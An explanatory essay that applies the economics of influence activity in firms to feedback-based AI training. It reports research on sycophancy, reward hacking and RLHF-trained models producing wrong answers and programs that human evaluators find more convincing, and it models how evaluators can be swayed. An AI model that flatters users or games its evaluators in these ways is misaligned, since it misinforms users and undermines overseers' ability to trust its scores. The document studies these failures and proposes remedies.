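# Organizational remedies for influence activity, applied to AI training on feedback

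## What influence activity is, and why training on feedback invites it

Influence activity is effort spent on swaying an evaluator's decision rather than on the work being judged. The idea comes from organizational economics, the study of how firms and agencies work internally. Since the late 1980s, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts have used it to explain why organizations so often limit their own managers' discretion with rules. AI developers face a similar problem. They adjust language models (programs that generate text) according to scores that people or other programs give the outputs. This training makes whatever scores well more common, including features that please the evaluator without improving the answer.

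Suppose an analyst wants a promotion. The head of department has to choose among several candidates and can't watch any of them closely, so relies heavily on qualifications. The analyst takes courses to collect certificates, partly during work hours, and the quarterly forecasts get worse. Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, similarly describe candidates for promotion who polish their credentials while their current work suffers.

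A user might tell a language model, wrongly, that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and ask why. The model could correct the user or give a friendly explanation that accepts the premise. If a rater (a human who scores or compares outputs) finds the friendly explanation nicer to read and marks it higher, training makes such explanations more likely, for this user and for others with other mistakes. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing raises the model's score, much as the certificates improve the analyst's chances, but it leaves the user misinformed.

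### Influence activity and influence cost

Influence activity can look a lot like ordinary effort or useful information, both of which an organization wants. An analyst who writes a better forecast improves the odds of promotion, but this is ordinary effort, and the firm gets a better forecast. If the head of department doesn't know that the analyst rescued an important client, sharing that information leaves the work unchanged but improves the promotion decision. A training course can combine effort, information and influence activity. The candidate may learn something, and the boss may learn something true about the candidate, but the course may still take far more time than either benefit is worth.

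Influence activity works even on honest decision makers, whereas bribery needs a corrupt one. An organization could therefore, in principle, eliminate bribery by appointing honest people. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a cash bribe is in itself only a transfer of money; the harm comes from the distorted decisions and the loss of trust.

Influence costs are the losses that influence activity causes, and Milgrom and Roberts list three kinds. The first is lost work. Employees spend time shading their reports or finding out what is on the agenda, and managers pass up risky but profitable investments because a failure would look bad. The second is worse decisions. In their example, the US Congress relies on the military for information about military spending. Congress knows that the military has reasons to shade that information, but it can't infer the truth from this, because rivalry between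 services, personal careers and real security concerns all lie behind the same requests. The third is the harm done by preventing influence activity. If a firm limits who may talk to the decision maker, some decisions go wrong for lack of information that somebody in the firm had, and this can happen even when the limits stop all lobbying.

Milgrom and Roberts think organizations have managers ignore attempts at influence where they can, but that often they can't, because decision makers need information that is often held by the people the decision will affect. Firms also have trouble committing to a promotion rule. A firm would like to promise to promote the most productive worker, because the promise makes everyone work harder. But once the work is done, the firm does better by promoting whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Employees expect this and put effort into looking qualified.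 So influence activity does harm even when the person in charge is incorruptible and too intelligent to meddle without good reason.

The argument does depend on discretion, the room an evaluator has to decide what the stated criteria leave open. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) explains why employees care so much about how managers use it. When changing jobs is costly, employment contracts usually fail to compensate people for what managers decide after hiring them, so a single decision can leave an employee much better or worse off.

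### How feedback-based training works

Feedback-based training makes a model more likely to produce outputs that an evaluator scores highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model.

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. They then sample several outputs for the same prompt (the user's message). The outputs differ because the model picks each piece of text at random, weighted by probability. Raters compare the outputs, often two at a time, and mark the better one.

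Training needs many scores, and human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers build a reward model, usually the same language model retrained to predict the score a rater would give. The common Bradley–Terry version assigns each output a number, and the gap between two outputs' numbers determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%.

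Developers then use the reward model to update the language model. The language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The algorithm also penalizes large departures from the language model's starting point. Developers repeat this many times, and no human reads most of what the reward model scores.

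The evaluator can be a reward model, a model judge, or a checker. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. A checker is a program, such as a test suite, that decides whether an output passes. Training on a checker's score is called training with verifiable rewards, and Lambert now treats both it and RLHF as parts of a larger set of techniques.

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and the proxy adds its own errors to those of the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of outputs built to isolate one surface feature at a time. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The surface features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and of −0.12 with people's. So raters wouldn't like some of what training rewards. When the training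 score rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for, researchers call this reward hacking.

None of this requires a model that wants approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that idealized RLHF reweights the outputs a model could already produce. An output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model agrees about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. Because this requires no motive, "effort" in the definition of influence activity has to be read loosely for a model, as whatever in the output raises the score by influencing the evaluator instead of improving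 the answer.

Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 outputs that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model produce several outputs per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more outputs made the winner sycophantic more often on those prompts, and less often on the rest, where correction scored higher. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias towards agreement to the raters, citing an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses matching the user's views. The 30–40% figure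 comes from outputs written deliberately to agree or correct, so a deployed chatbot may agree with its users more or less often than that.

### An experiment with human evaluators

People may be harder to fool than a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In the study, people judged outputs from two models before and after RLHF. Each model had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

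In the question-answering task, the model had to pick one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The other task was programming. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare people's verdicts with the truth. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on human judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests.

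The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues reported these changes:

| Training setup | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
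| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any setup. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses the result, gives the change in correctness for the general reward model as −1.8, compared with the +9.4 in approval.

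Wen and colleagues also examined how training changed the wrong outputs. Before training, an argument might start by defending answer A and end by defending B. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier wrong programs typically failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

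These numbers now need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that in the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage and the model in training saw only a short opening piece of it. They estimate that 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can do little except guess, and an evaluator without the passage can't tell a good guess from a bad one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

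They then repaired the setup by using a newer model, giving both the model and the reward model full passages, and allowing room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, yet reward hacking did not return. The older model or the way they prompted it must also have contributed to the reward hacking, although they attribute it entirely to the missing text in their summary.

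Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the programming effect. The original team replies there that truncation is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage imitates real raters, who can't check a long source for every output. This describes hurried raters fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the original paper's claim to have studied standard practice, since that paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the withheld passage.

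The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. They dispute how large the effect is when the feedback comes from hired raters, and the question-answering figures are a poor guide to that. The figures better fit the narrower claim that a model benefits from persuading the evaluator when the evaluator can't check the answer and the model is unlikely to get it right. Congress is in much the same position as that evaluator when it reviews the military budget.

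Explanations can mislead people even without this training. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. Participants accepted more answers as correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was especially high when the explanation gave only arguments for the answer, and lowest when it also gave arguments against it.

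## The remedies Milgrom and Roberts proposed, and their counterparts in training

Managers often can't keep a promise to ignore lobbying, because once it has happened, they do better by listening. Several of the remedies Milgrom and Roberts proposed limit an organization's discretion in advance. AI developers can copy some of them in a training pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns scores into changes in a model.

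### Why ignoring influence fails

Suppose headquarters announces that it will set next year's budgets without reading memos from the divisions. A division head writes one anyway, pleading for money but also including sales figures that headquarters doesn't have. The week spent writing the memo is lost whether or not headquarters reads it, and reading it will probably improve the budget. So headquarters reads it, and next year every division sends a memo.

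Economists call such a policy dynamically inconsistent because the decision maker wants to adopt it beforehand but abandon it when the time comes. The firm that promises to promote its most productive worker has the same trouble keeping its word. Punishing employees for pleading their case is a poor substitute when they do it in the same memo that reports the figures, because they would stop reporting the figures too.

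In their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, Milgrom and Roberts describe a conglomerate that may have failed in this way. Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary, but the resolution was not binding. Houston paid its key people large production bonuses, and a Tenneco executive explained that the company had to "ensure internal equity" in pay. Within a year Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Milgrom and Roberts think the most likely cause was excessive intervention. Either Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut generous pay, or other divisions envied it and made the exception hard to maintain. They offer no test of this reading.

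Seeing through the lobbying doesn't stop it either. In *Lobbying, Pandering, and Information in the Firm*, the law professor Badawi gives the example of managers who massage quarterly earnings. Observers expect this and mark the figures down. If a firm reports honest figures, observers mark those down too and conclude that the firm is in worse health than it is, so managers keep massaging the earnings.

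### Which decisions to take out of managers' hands

Milgrom argues that organizations should limit discretion most where a decision matters greatly to the people affected and little to the organization. For example, staff care a great deal about who works over Christmas, but if they are all equally able, the choice barely affects the firm's output. If a manager decides case by case, people will spend time lobbying the manager. A rota prevents this with almost no loss to the firm. Closing one of two factories also matters greatly to the people affected, but a rigid rule that picks the wrong factory could ruin the firm, so it has more reason to tolerate some lobbying.

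In training, the equivalent of a decision that matters to the people affected is a choice that changes the score a lot. Suppose two outputs give the same correct answer, but one opens by praising the question. If raters are free to reward the praise, training will produce more of it, although users learn nothing from it. A rule that praise earns no points does users very little harm. The surface features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are good candidates for such rules, since reward models scored outputs with them higher while people, if anything, slightly disliked them. Mentioning a rare side effect in a medical answer may also change the score, but users can suffer if a fixed rule gets that choice wrong.

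### Access, criteria and pay

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, describe three ways an organization can reduce influence activity. It can limit access to decision makers and participation in decisions. It can change its decision criteria to favor people who perform well in productive work. It can also pay people directly to spend their effort as it wishes. They show that an efficiently designed organization always changes access and criteria first and uses payments only as a last resort.

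For promotions, a firm could change the criteria by giving extra credit for performance in the current job, even when another candidate looks slightly better suited to the new one. Candidates then have a reason to keep working instead of collecting certificates. If the extra credit is small, the firm loses little, because it changes the outcome only when two candidates are nearly equal. This may be part of why changes in criteria come before pay.

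Firms also combine these methods. Milgrom and Roberts point to large Japanese firms of the time, which consulted employees widely without inviting much lobbying. Key decision makers had jobs for life, people of the same age earned similar salaries, and promotion went largely by seniority. Employees therefore had little to gain personally from a decision, so the firm could consult them more safely. A drawback of such policies is that less qualified people get important posts. At other firms with such policies, valued employees quit because moving is the only way to earn more.

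A more drastic remedy is to separate the units. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the threat of layoffs in a firm with several units creates influence costs that a firm with a single focus would largely avoid. This helps explain why firms sell units that perform badly. Some universities take a milder step and make each school fund itself from its own revenue. Professors can still complain that another school is richer, but they gain less by complaining because the university can't easily move the money.

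### Powell's model of the closed door

Restricting communication reduces lobbying but also makes decisions less informed. *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (2012), by the economist Michael Powell, quantifies both effects so that they can be compared. Powell's model has two managers and two decisions, but one decision is enough to show the reasoning.

Headquarters must choose a division's budget, but nobody knows the division's prospects, a number $s$. Headquarters wants the budget to equal $s$, and the division head wants it to equal $s + D$, where $D$ is their disagreement. Each side has a stake, which measures how much it cares. Its loss is half its stake times the squared gap between the actual budget and the one it wants.

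The division head chooses an amount of influence, $x$, before any evidence arrives. In one of Powell's examples, managers change the wording of questions in consumer focus groups. Influence costs the division head $x^2/2$. The cost rises at an increasing rate because the first hours of lobbying displace trivial tasks and later ones displace important work. *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013, revised version) describes a severe case at IBM. After the company took decisions away from its PC division in 1984, the division's head regularly spent several days a week at headquarters seeking approvals and handling internal politics, and left much of the division's business to others.

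Both sides then see a signal, $y = s + x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Headquarters can't observe $x$, but it can work out how much influence the division head has reason to exert. It subtracts this expected amount, $\hat{x}$, from the signal. Because the signal is noisy, headquarters moves only part of the way from its prior estimate (its best guess before the signal, here zero) toward the result:

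$d = w\,(y - \hat{x})$

Here $d$ is the budget and $w$ is the weight on the signal. The weight equals the signal's precision divided by the sum of the signal's precision and the prior's. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a less noisy signal gets more weight.

Now consider the division head's choice. One more unit of influence raises the budget by $w$. When headquarters expects the right amount of influence, the budget falls short of the division head's ideal by $D$ on average. Raising it slightly is therefore worth the division head's stake times $D$ per unit of budget, and one more unit of influence is worth stake × $D$ × $w$. It costs $x$. The division head stops where the two are equal:

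influence = stake × disagreement × weight on the signal

In this equilibrium, headquarters subtracts exactly the influence that the division head exerted, so the budget is as good as it would have been without any influence. The division head's effort is wasted, but it doesn't fall to zero. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, explains why for a very similar model: if the decision maker expected no lobbying, lobbying would work especially well, so somebody would do it.

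The organization can adjust each factor in the formula. It can lower the stake by weakening incentives, and lower the disagreement by choosing a narrower strategy on which managers agree. It can lower the weight on the signal by limiting managers' access to decision makers, or by hiring outside consultants so that headquarters knows more before the signal arrives.

### A worked example

If both stakes are 1, the prior's precision is 1 and the signal's precision is 3, then the weight is 0.75. With a disagreement of 2, influence is 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5, and its cost is 1.5²/2 = 1.125.

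If headquarters closes the door, it gets no signal for the division head to influence, so it sets the budget at its prior estimate. The expected squared error is then 1, compared with 0.25 when it uses the signal. Each side loses half of the extra 0.75. Their combined loss of 0.75 is less than 1.125, so closing the door is better. The disagreement hurts the division head equally under both policies, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

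Powell also allows a partly closed door, which adds noise to the signal and so reduces the weight placed on it. The table gives the joint loss under each policy, relative to an open door with no influence.

| Disagreement | Influence, door open | Loss, door open | Loss, door closed | Lowest loss with any setting of the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.28 (fully open) |
| 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 (weight cut to 0.375) |
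| 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.625 (weight cut to 0.25) |

An open door and a closed door do equally well at a disagreement of about 1.63. A partly open door does better than either, both at that level and at 2. Halving the weight halves the influence and cuts its cost to a quarter, while the firm loses only half the value of the information.

The example also shows why headquarters has trouble committing to ignore the signal. If it ignores the signal, its own expected loss is 0.5. If it looks, its loss is only 0.125, because the division head bears the cost of the influence. Headquarters therefore always wants to break its commitment and look, even when both sides together would do better if it didn't.

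The case for cutting off communication is stronger when the same people make more decisions. If headquarters sets two such budgets from one signal, influence activity doubles and its cost quadruples, but the information is worth only twice as much. Cutting off communication therefore breaks even at a lower level of disagreement, about 1.15.

Powell uses the model to warn that comparisons between firms can mislead. Firms with more internal disagreement perform worse and have more reason to adopt closed-door policies, so these policies will be correlated with poor performance even where they help. If such firms chose their policies well, forcing them to open up would make them perform even worse. Comparisons of training pipelines could mislead in the same way if developers adopt strict scoring mainly where models have already learned to exploit loose scoring.

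### When the evaluator doesn't discount

Powell assumes that headquarters correctly discounts for influence, so influence never makes its decision worse. He notes that this leaves out cases where the information is too complex to unscramble. A reward model in training is closer to those cases. It learned from ratings of earlier outputs, and developers often leave it frozen while the language model changes. It may have learned some of the raters' skepticism, but it can't adjust to new kinds of influence.

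The following extension, which is not in Powell's paper, changes two assumptions. First, the evaluator stops discounting, so $\hat{x}$ is always zero. In the example with a disagreement of 2, influence then falls from 1.5 to 0.96, because influence now moves the decision, and each move toward the influencer's ideal leaves less to gain from the next. The decision moves by 0.72 toward that ideal, so influence does more damage to the decision than before, even though there is less of it.

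Second, influence no longer has any downside for the influencer, who increases it until the gap closes, at $w x = D$. Influence is then 2/0.75, or about 2.67, and the decision moves by 2 on average, to the influencer's ideal.

Reducing the weight on the signal without removing it no longer works when influence is free. If the evaluator cuts the weight from 0.75 to 0.25, influence rises from 2.67 to 8, and the decision still moves by 2. The same is true at any weight above zero, so the evaluator has to either ignore the signal completely or find a way to make influence costly.

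The choice between an open and a closed door also changes. Powell adds up both sides' losses, and with equal stakes the influencer gains from the shifted decision what the evaluator loses. That may be right for a firm, but in training nobody regards a high score as a benefit to the model, so only the evaluator's loss should count. With a disagreement of 1, the evaluator loses 0.625 with an open door and 0.5 with a closed one. Closing is therefore better at a level of disagreement where openness was better in Powell's original model. The break-even level, above which closing is better, drops from 1.63 to about 0.87.

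Developers can restore some discounting by retraining the reward model on recent outputs. But the economic model has no equilibrium as long as the influencer gives up nothing by exerting influence. The influencer always gains by exerting more than the evaluator expects, so the evaluator has to keep expecting more.

Real training lies somewhere between these cases, because influence in training is easy but usually meets some resistance. The penalty for departing from the language model's starting point discourages influence, and training has difficulty reinforcing a trick that the model never produces. The extension is therefore a limit that training may approach if the penalty is weak and training goes on for long enough.

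### The counterparts in training

Developers can limit an evaluator's discretion with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, each marked as met or not met. A checker allows even less discretion. Developers can restrict communication by blinding, which removes some information from what the evaluator sees, and by masking, which keeps the evaluated party from knowing who will evaluate it or by which criteria.

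| Remedy in an organization | What it changes in Powell's terms | Counterpart in training | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules instead of discretion | Lowers the weight on what can be influenced | A rubric or a checker | Qualities outside the rules earn nothing |
| Limits on what the decision maker hears | Lowers the weight, to zero if complete | Blinding | The evaluator may need the hidden information |
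| Limits on access to the decision maker | Makes influence harder to aim | Masking | The model may also learn less about what evaluators want |
| Criteria that favor productive work | Moves the stake from appearances to the work | More credit for accuracy, less for a pleasing manner | Some good outputs score too low |
| Flatter pay | Lowers the stake | Weaker rewards, or a stronger penalty for departing from the starting point | The model learns the task more slowly |
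| Direct pay for the desired effort | Gives productive work a reward of its own | An extra reward or penalty for a particular behavior | One more score to exploit |
| Outside consultants | Improve the evaluator's prior knowledge | A reference answer or independent research for the evaluator | Extra expense |
| A third party as decision maker | Depends on how easily the third party is swayed | A model judge instead of a human rater | The judge may have weaknesses of its own |

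The entry on third parties rests on a remark that Powell does not model. He suggests that an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters might decide well but would attract a lot of influence activity. A model judge may be uninformed in the same sense if it has to get its facts from the output it is grading.

Two organizational remedies are missing from the table. The first, separating the units, has no close counterpart in training, although developers could train separate models for separate tasks. The second is to give the decision to the party that cares most about it. Badawi explains that this suits firms because people who decide for themselves have nobody to lobby. In training, the model would then set its own score, and developers would learn nothing from the evaluation.

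### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can commit to ignoring information in a way that managers can't. A manager has to resist the temptation to use it every time, whereas developers can write a scoring program that never receives the user's stated opinion, so the evaluator can't start using that opinion halfway through a run. The commitment covers only that run, however. Developers see the results afterwards and can change the rubric or restore the missing information before the next run. They need this freedom to correct mistakes, but it moves the commitment problem from the evaluator to the people who design the evaluation. Freezing the evaluator also has a drawback that a manager's promise lacks, because a frozen evaluator can't learn to discount new influence.

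A firm can ignore all attempts to influence a decision, but doing the same in training is useless. A company can promote by seniority and still get work out of its staff, because wages, supervisors and professional pride also motivate them. In feedback-based training, only the score determines which outputs the model learns to produce more often. If the evaluator ignored the outputs and gave every one the same score, the reweighting formula from Shapira and colleagues would multiply every output's probability by the same factor, and the model would not change. So developers have to make the evaluator ignore particular items in an output while still judging the rest. This is hard when the same sentence both gives evidence and tries to persuade, as in the division head's memo.

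The disagreement in Powell's model also has a fixed size. Gibbons imagines a division that wants more capital than headquarters would give it, but only up to a point, because with too much capital it couldn't deliver the returns headquarters would expect. Training on a score has no such built-in limit. If longer answers score higher, training favors still longer ones until the evaluator starts scoring them lower or the penalty stops the change. A developer therefore can't measure the disagreement once, find it below break-even, and leave the door open for the rest of training.

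The biggest difference between Powell's firm and training is what is lost. In the firm, the decision comes out right but the division head's time is wasted. Persuasive wording may take a model some extra computing, but no other job goes undone because of it, so most of Powell's influence cost disappears. The loss in training is in what the model learns from outputs that won by pleasing the evaluator. An analyst can stop collecting certificates once promoted, but after scoring ends the model keeps what it learned, and users receive the results when no evaluator is involved.

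## Rules against managers' judgment: evidence from firms and public agencies

The most direct way to stop people from swaying a manager is to replace the manager's judgment with a rule. How well this works depends on what the manager knows and what the rule measures. Researchers have studied this in hiring, pollution control and government purchasing, with differing results. They mostly measured the quality of decisions rather than the time people spent lobbying. That suits a comparison with AI training, where bad decisions about what to reward matter much more than wasted effort.

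### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call center work. The firms had started using an online test of computer skills, personality and reactions to situations at work. The company that sold the test had checked which answers predicted success in the job, and its algorithm used those answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

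The median worker in these jobs stayed 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so the firms cared a great deal about how long people stayed. Because the test reached different locations at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing lengthened job tenure by just over 25%.

Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions to find out whether managers were right to overrule the test. A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The researchers divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies, and the resulting rate averaged 22%.

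A manager may make an exception because the interview revealed something that the test missed, or just because they liked the applicant. The firm can't tell which from a single hire. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with 6% shorter tenure for the workers hired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

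This compares managers with each other, but a firm considering a rule needs to know how managers' choices compare with the test's. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate is imprecise. The gap was clearer when managers hired reds first. The greens they had passed over stayed roughly 14% longer than those reds, and the yellows roughly 12% longer. These comparisons may slightly overstate the test's advantage, because passed-over applicants who are eventually hired may be better than those who never are.

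Managers might also have picked people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the six firms that recorded output per hour. A harder problem is that they couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager hires a yellow one, the data show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The result held when they kept only groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely.

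No firm in the study took the hiring decision away from its managers, so the study can't show what a strict rule would have done. Even if frequent overruling does harm, a few exceptions by a well-informed manager may still help, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a firm could limit exceptions instead of banning them. They also warn against applying the result to skilled work. The employees in the study worked alone on one simple task, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes.

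### Inspectors who choose where to look

Judgment did much better in a study of pollution inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

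According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the study, the regulator punished only plants far above the legal limit, and its staff were already visiting many of those. The extra inspections found more plants polluting at one or two times the limit, but no more at five or ten times. Another visit was unlikely to bring a typical plant a penalty, because its readings were too low.

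When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that staff expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of how plants respond to inspections. In simulations with that model, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

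The regulator achieved this with poor information. According to Microeconomic Insights, it judged a plant's whole year from a couple of spot checks lasting about half an hour each. But the staff's judgment was compared with a weak alternative, random assignment, which uses no information about the plants, whereas the hiring test used a lot of information about applicants. A rule that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might have matched or beaten the staff, and the threefold figure isn't evidence either way.

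The study also concerns a limited kind of discretion, since staff chose which plants to inspect but still had to measure the chimney emissions. Developers could divide the work similarly, with a model judge choosing which outputs deserve an expensive check and a checker or an expert deciding whether they pass. An output that impressed the judge might avoid the check, but the judge's opinion would not help it pass one.

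### Purchasing officers and their monitors

Controls on judgment can also cost more than the abuses they prevent. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* with 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan. With the provincial government, they shifted authority from the officials who monitor purchases to the officers who make them. Prices fell by 9% and quality didn't suffer. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year.

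The monitors' behavior partly explains this result, which may seem odd if the danger is that officers will pocket public money. An official who can withhold approval also has discretion, so the reform moved discretion from one person to another instead of replacing a rule with judgment. A developer who adopts a rubric also moves discretion, because someone or something still has to decide whether an output meets each criterion.

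VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that Punjab's elaborate checks before purchase probably do more harm than good, and recommends more autonomy combined with rigorous audits afterwards. The advice about audits applies poorly to feedback-based training, because developers can't rely on the prospect of an audit to deter a model. An officer who expects an audit has a reason to behave well beforehand, but an audit changes a model only if its result enters the score. By the time developers find a problem, the model may already have learned from the outputs involved, though they can return to an earlier version.

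### Why a less accurate rule can still be better

The hiring study suggests using a rule when it is more accurate than the manager. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, show that a firm may be right to lean on a rule even when it is less accurate. Nobody in their model lobbies. The supervisor simply likes some subordinates more than others, and the firm has a second measure of performance that the supervisor can't alter. The worker's pay combines the two:

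pay = base + (weight on report × supervisor's report) + (weight on second measure × second measure)

A supervisor who likes a worker will inflate the report. To discourage this, the firm cuts the supervisor's pay when the report differs from the second measure, and the cut grows with the square of the gap. The supervisor inflates the report until a little more would cost as much as it is worth:

bias = liking × weight on report / price of bias

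Liking is how much the supervisor values an extra dollar of pay for the worker, and the penalty rate is how steeply the penalty for bias rises. Suppose liking is 0.5 and the penalty rate is 1. If the report has a weight of 0.8 in pay, the supervisor inflates it by 0.4, and the worker's pay rises by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the weight is 0.4, the supervisor inflates the report by 0.2, and pay rises by 0.08. Halving the weight therefore halves the inflation and cuts the undeserved pay to a quarter.

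Because the bias grows with the weight on the report, a firm that loses from favoritism does better to put less weight on the report than its accuracy would justify, and more on the second measure. If the bias were the same at every weight, the firm could weight the two measures by accuracy alone. Prendergast and Topel see this as an explanation for bureaucratic rules. They cite a finding that only 14% of nonunion firms base layoffs on productivity alone, ignoring seniority. They also describe an economics department that grants tenure for six articles in refereed journals, one of them in a top-five journal, with little weight on what senior colleagues think of the research. These examples are illustrations, and the paper doesn't test the theory against data.

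The model can also justify more discretion. Supervisors in it enjoy having power over others, and if the firm can pay them less in return, it may gain by giving their reports extra weight. This reason does not apply to AI training, because developers have no reason to value a rater's enjoyment of power.

In training, the bias also grows for a different reason. The more strongly training favors high scores, the more the model's outputs shift toward whatever the evaluator overrates, even though a rater usually gains nothing when a particular output wins. An evaluator that was accurate enough on a sample of ordinary outputs can therefore be too inaccurate to train on, so developers have the same reason as the firm to lean toward a cruder measure that is harder to influence.

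### Using both kinds of measure

A firm can still use a supervisor's report even when it is unsafe to base pay on it. In one version of Prendergast and Topel's model, where workers don't mind risk, pay depends only on the second measure, while the supervisor's report still guides which job each worker gets. The supervisor has no reason to distort the report because it no longer affects anyone's pay. Developers do much the same when they keep a reference score, which comes from a stronger evaluator, out of training. The score stays informative partly because training never rewards the model for raising it.

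If management checks a supervisor's reports against the second measure and cuts the supervisor's pay for disagreeing, the supervisor will try to guess what management believes and report something close to it. Good workers then look worse than they are and bad ones look better. In an earlier version of the paper, Prendergast and Topel (1993) wrote that direct monitoring of supervisors creates "yes men". Developers who pay raters for agreeing with other raters risk the same thing, because a rater who spots an unusual error has a reason not to report it.

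Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found a different difficulty in combining measures. Suppose a shop pays its staff commission on sales, which it can write into a contract, and also promises a bonus for treating customers well, which only the manager can judge. The manager could save money by denying that anyone earned the bonus, but staff would then stop believing the promise, leaving the shop with commission alone. If commission works nearly as well by itself, the shop loses little by cheating, so staff don't trust the promise in the first place. A better objective measure can therefore make a useful subjective one unworkable. In other cases, combining the two is profitable when using either alone would not be.

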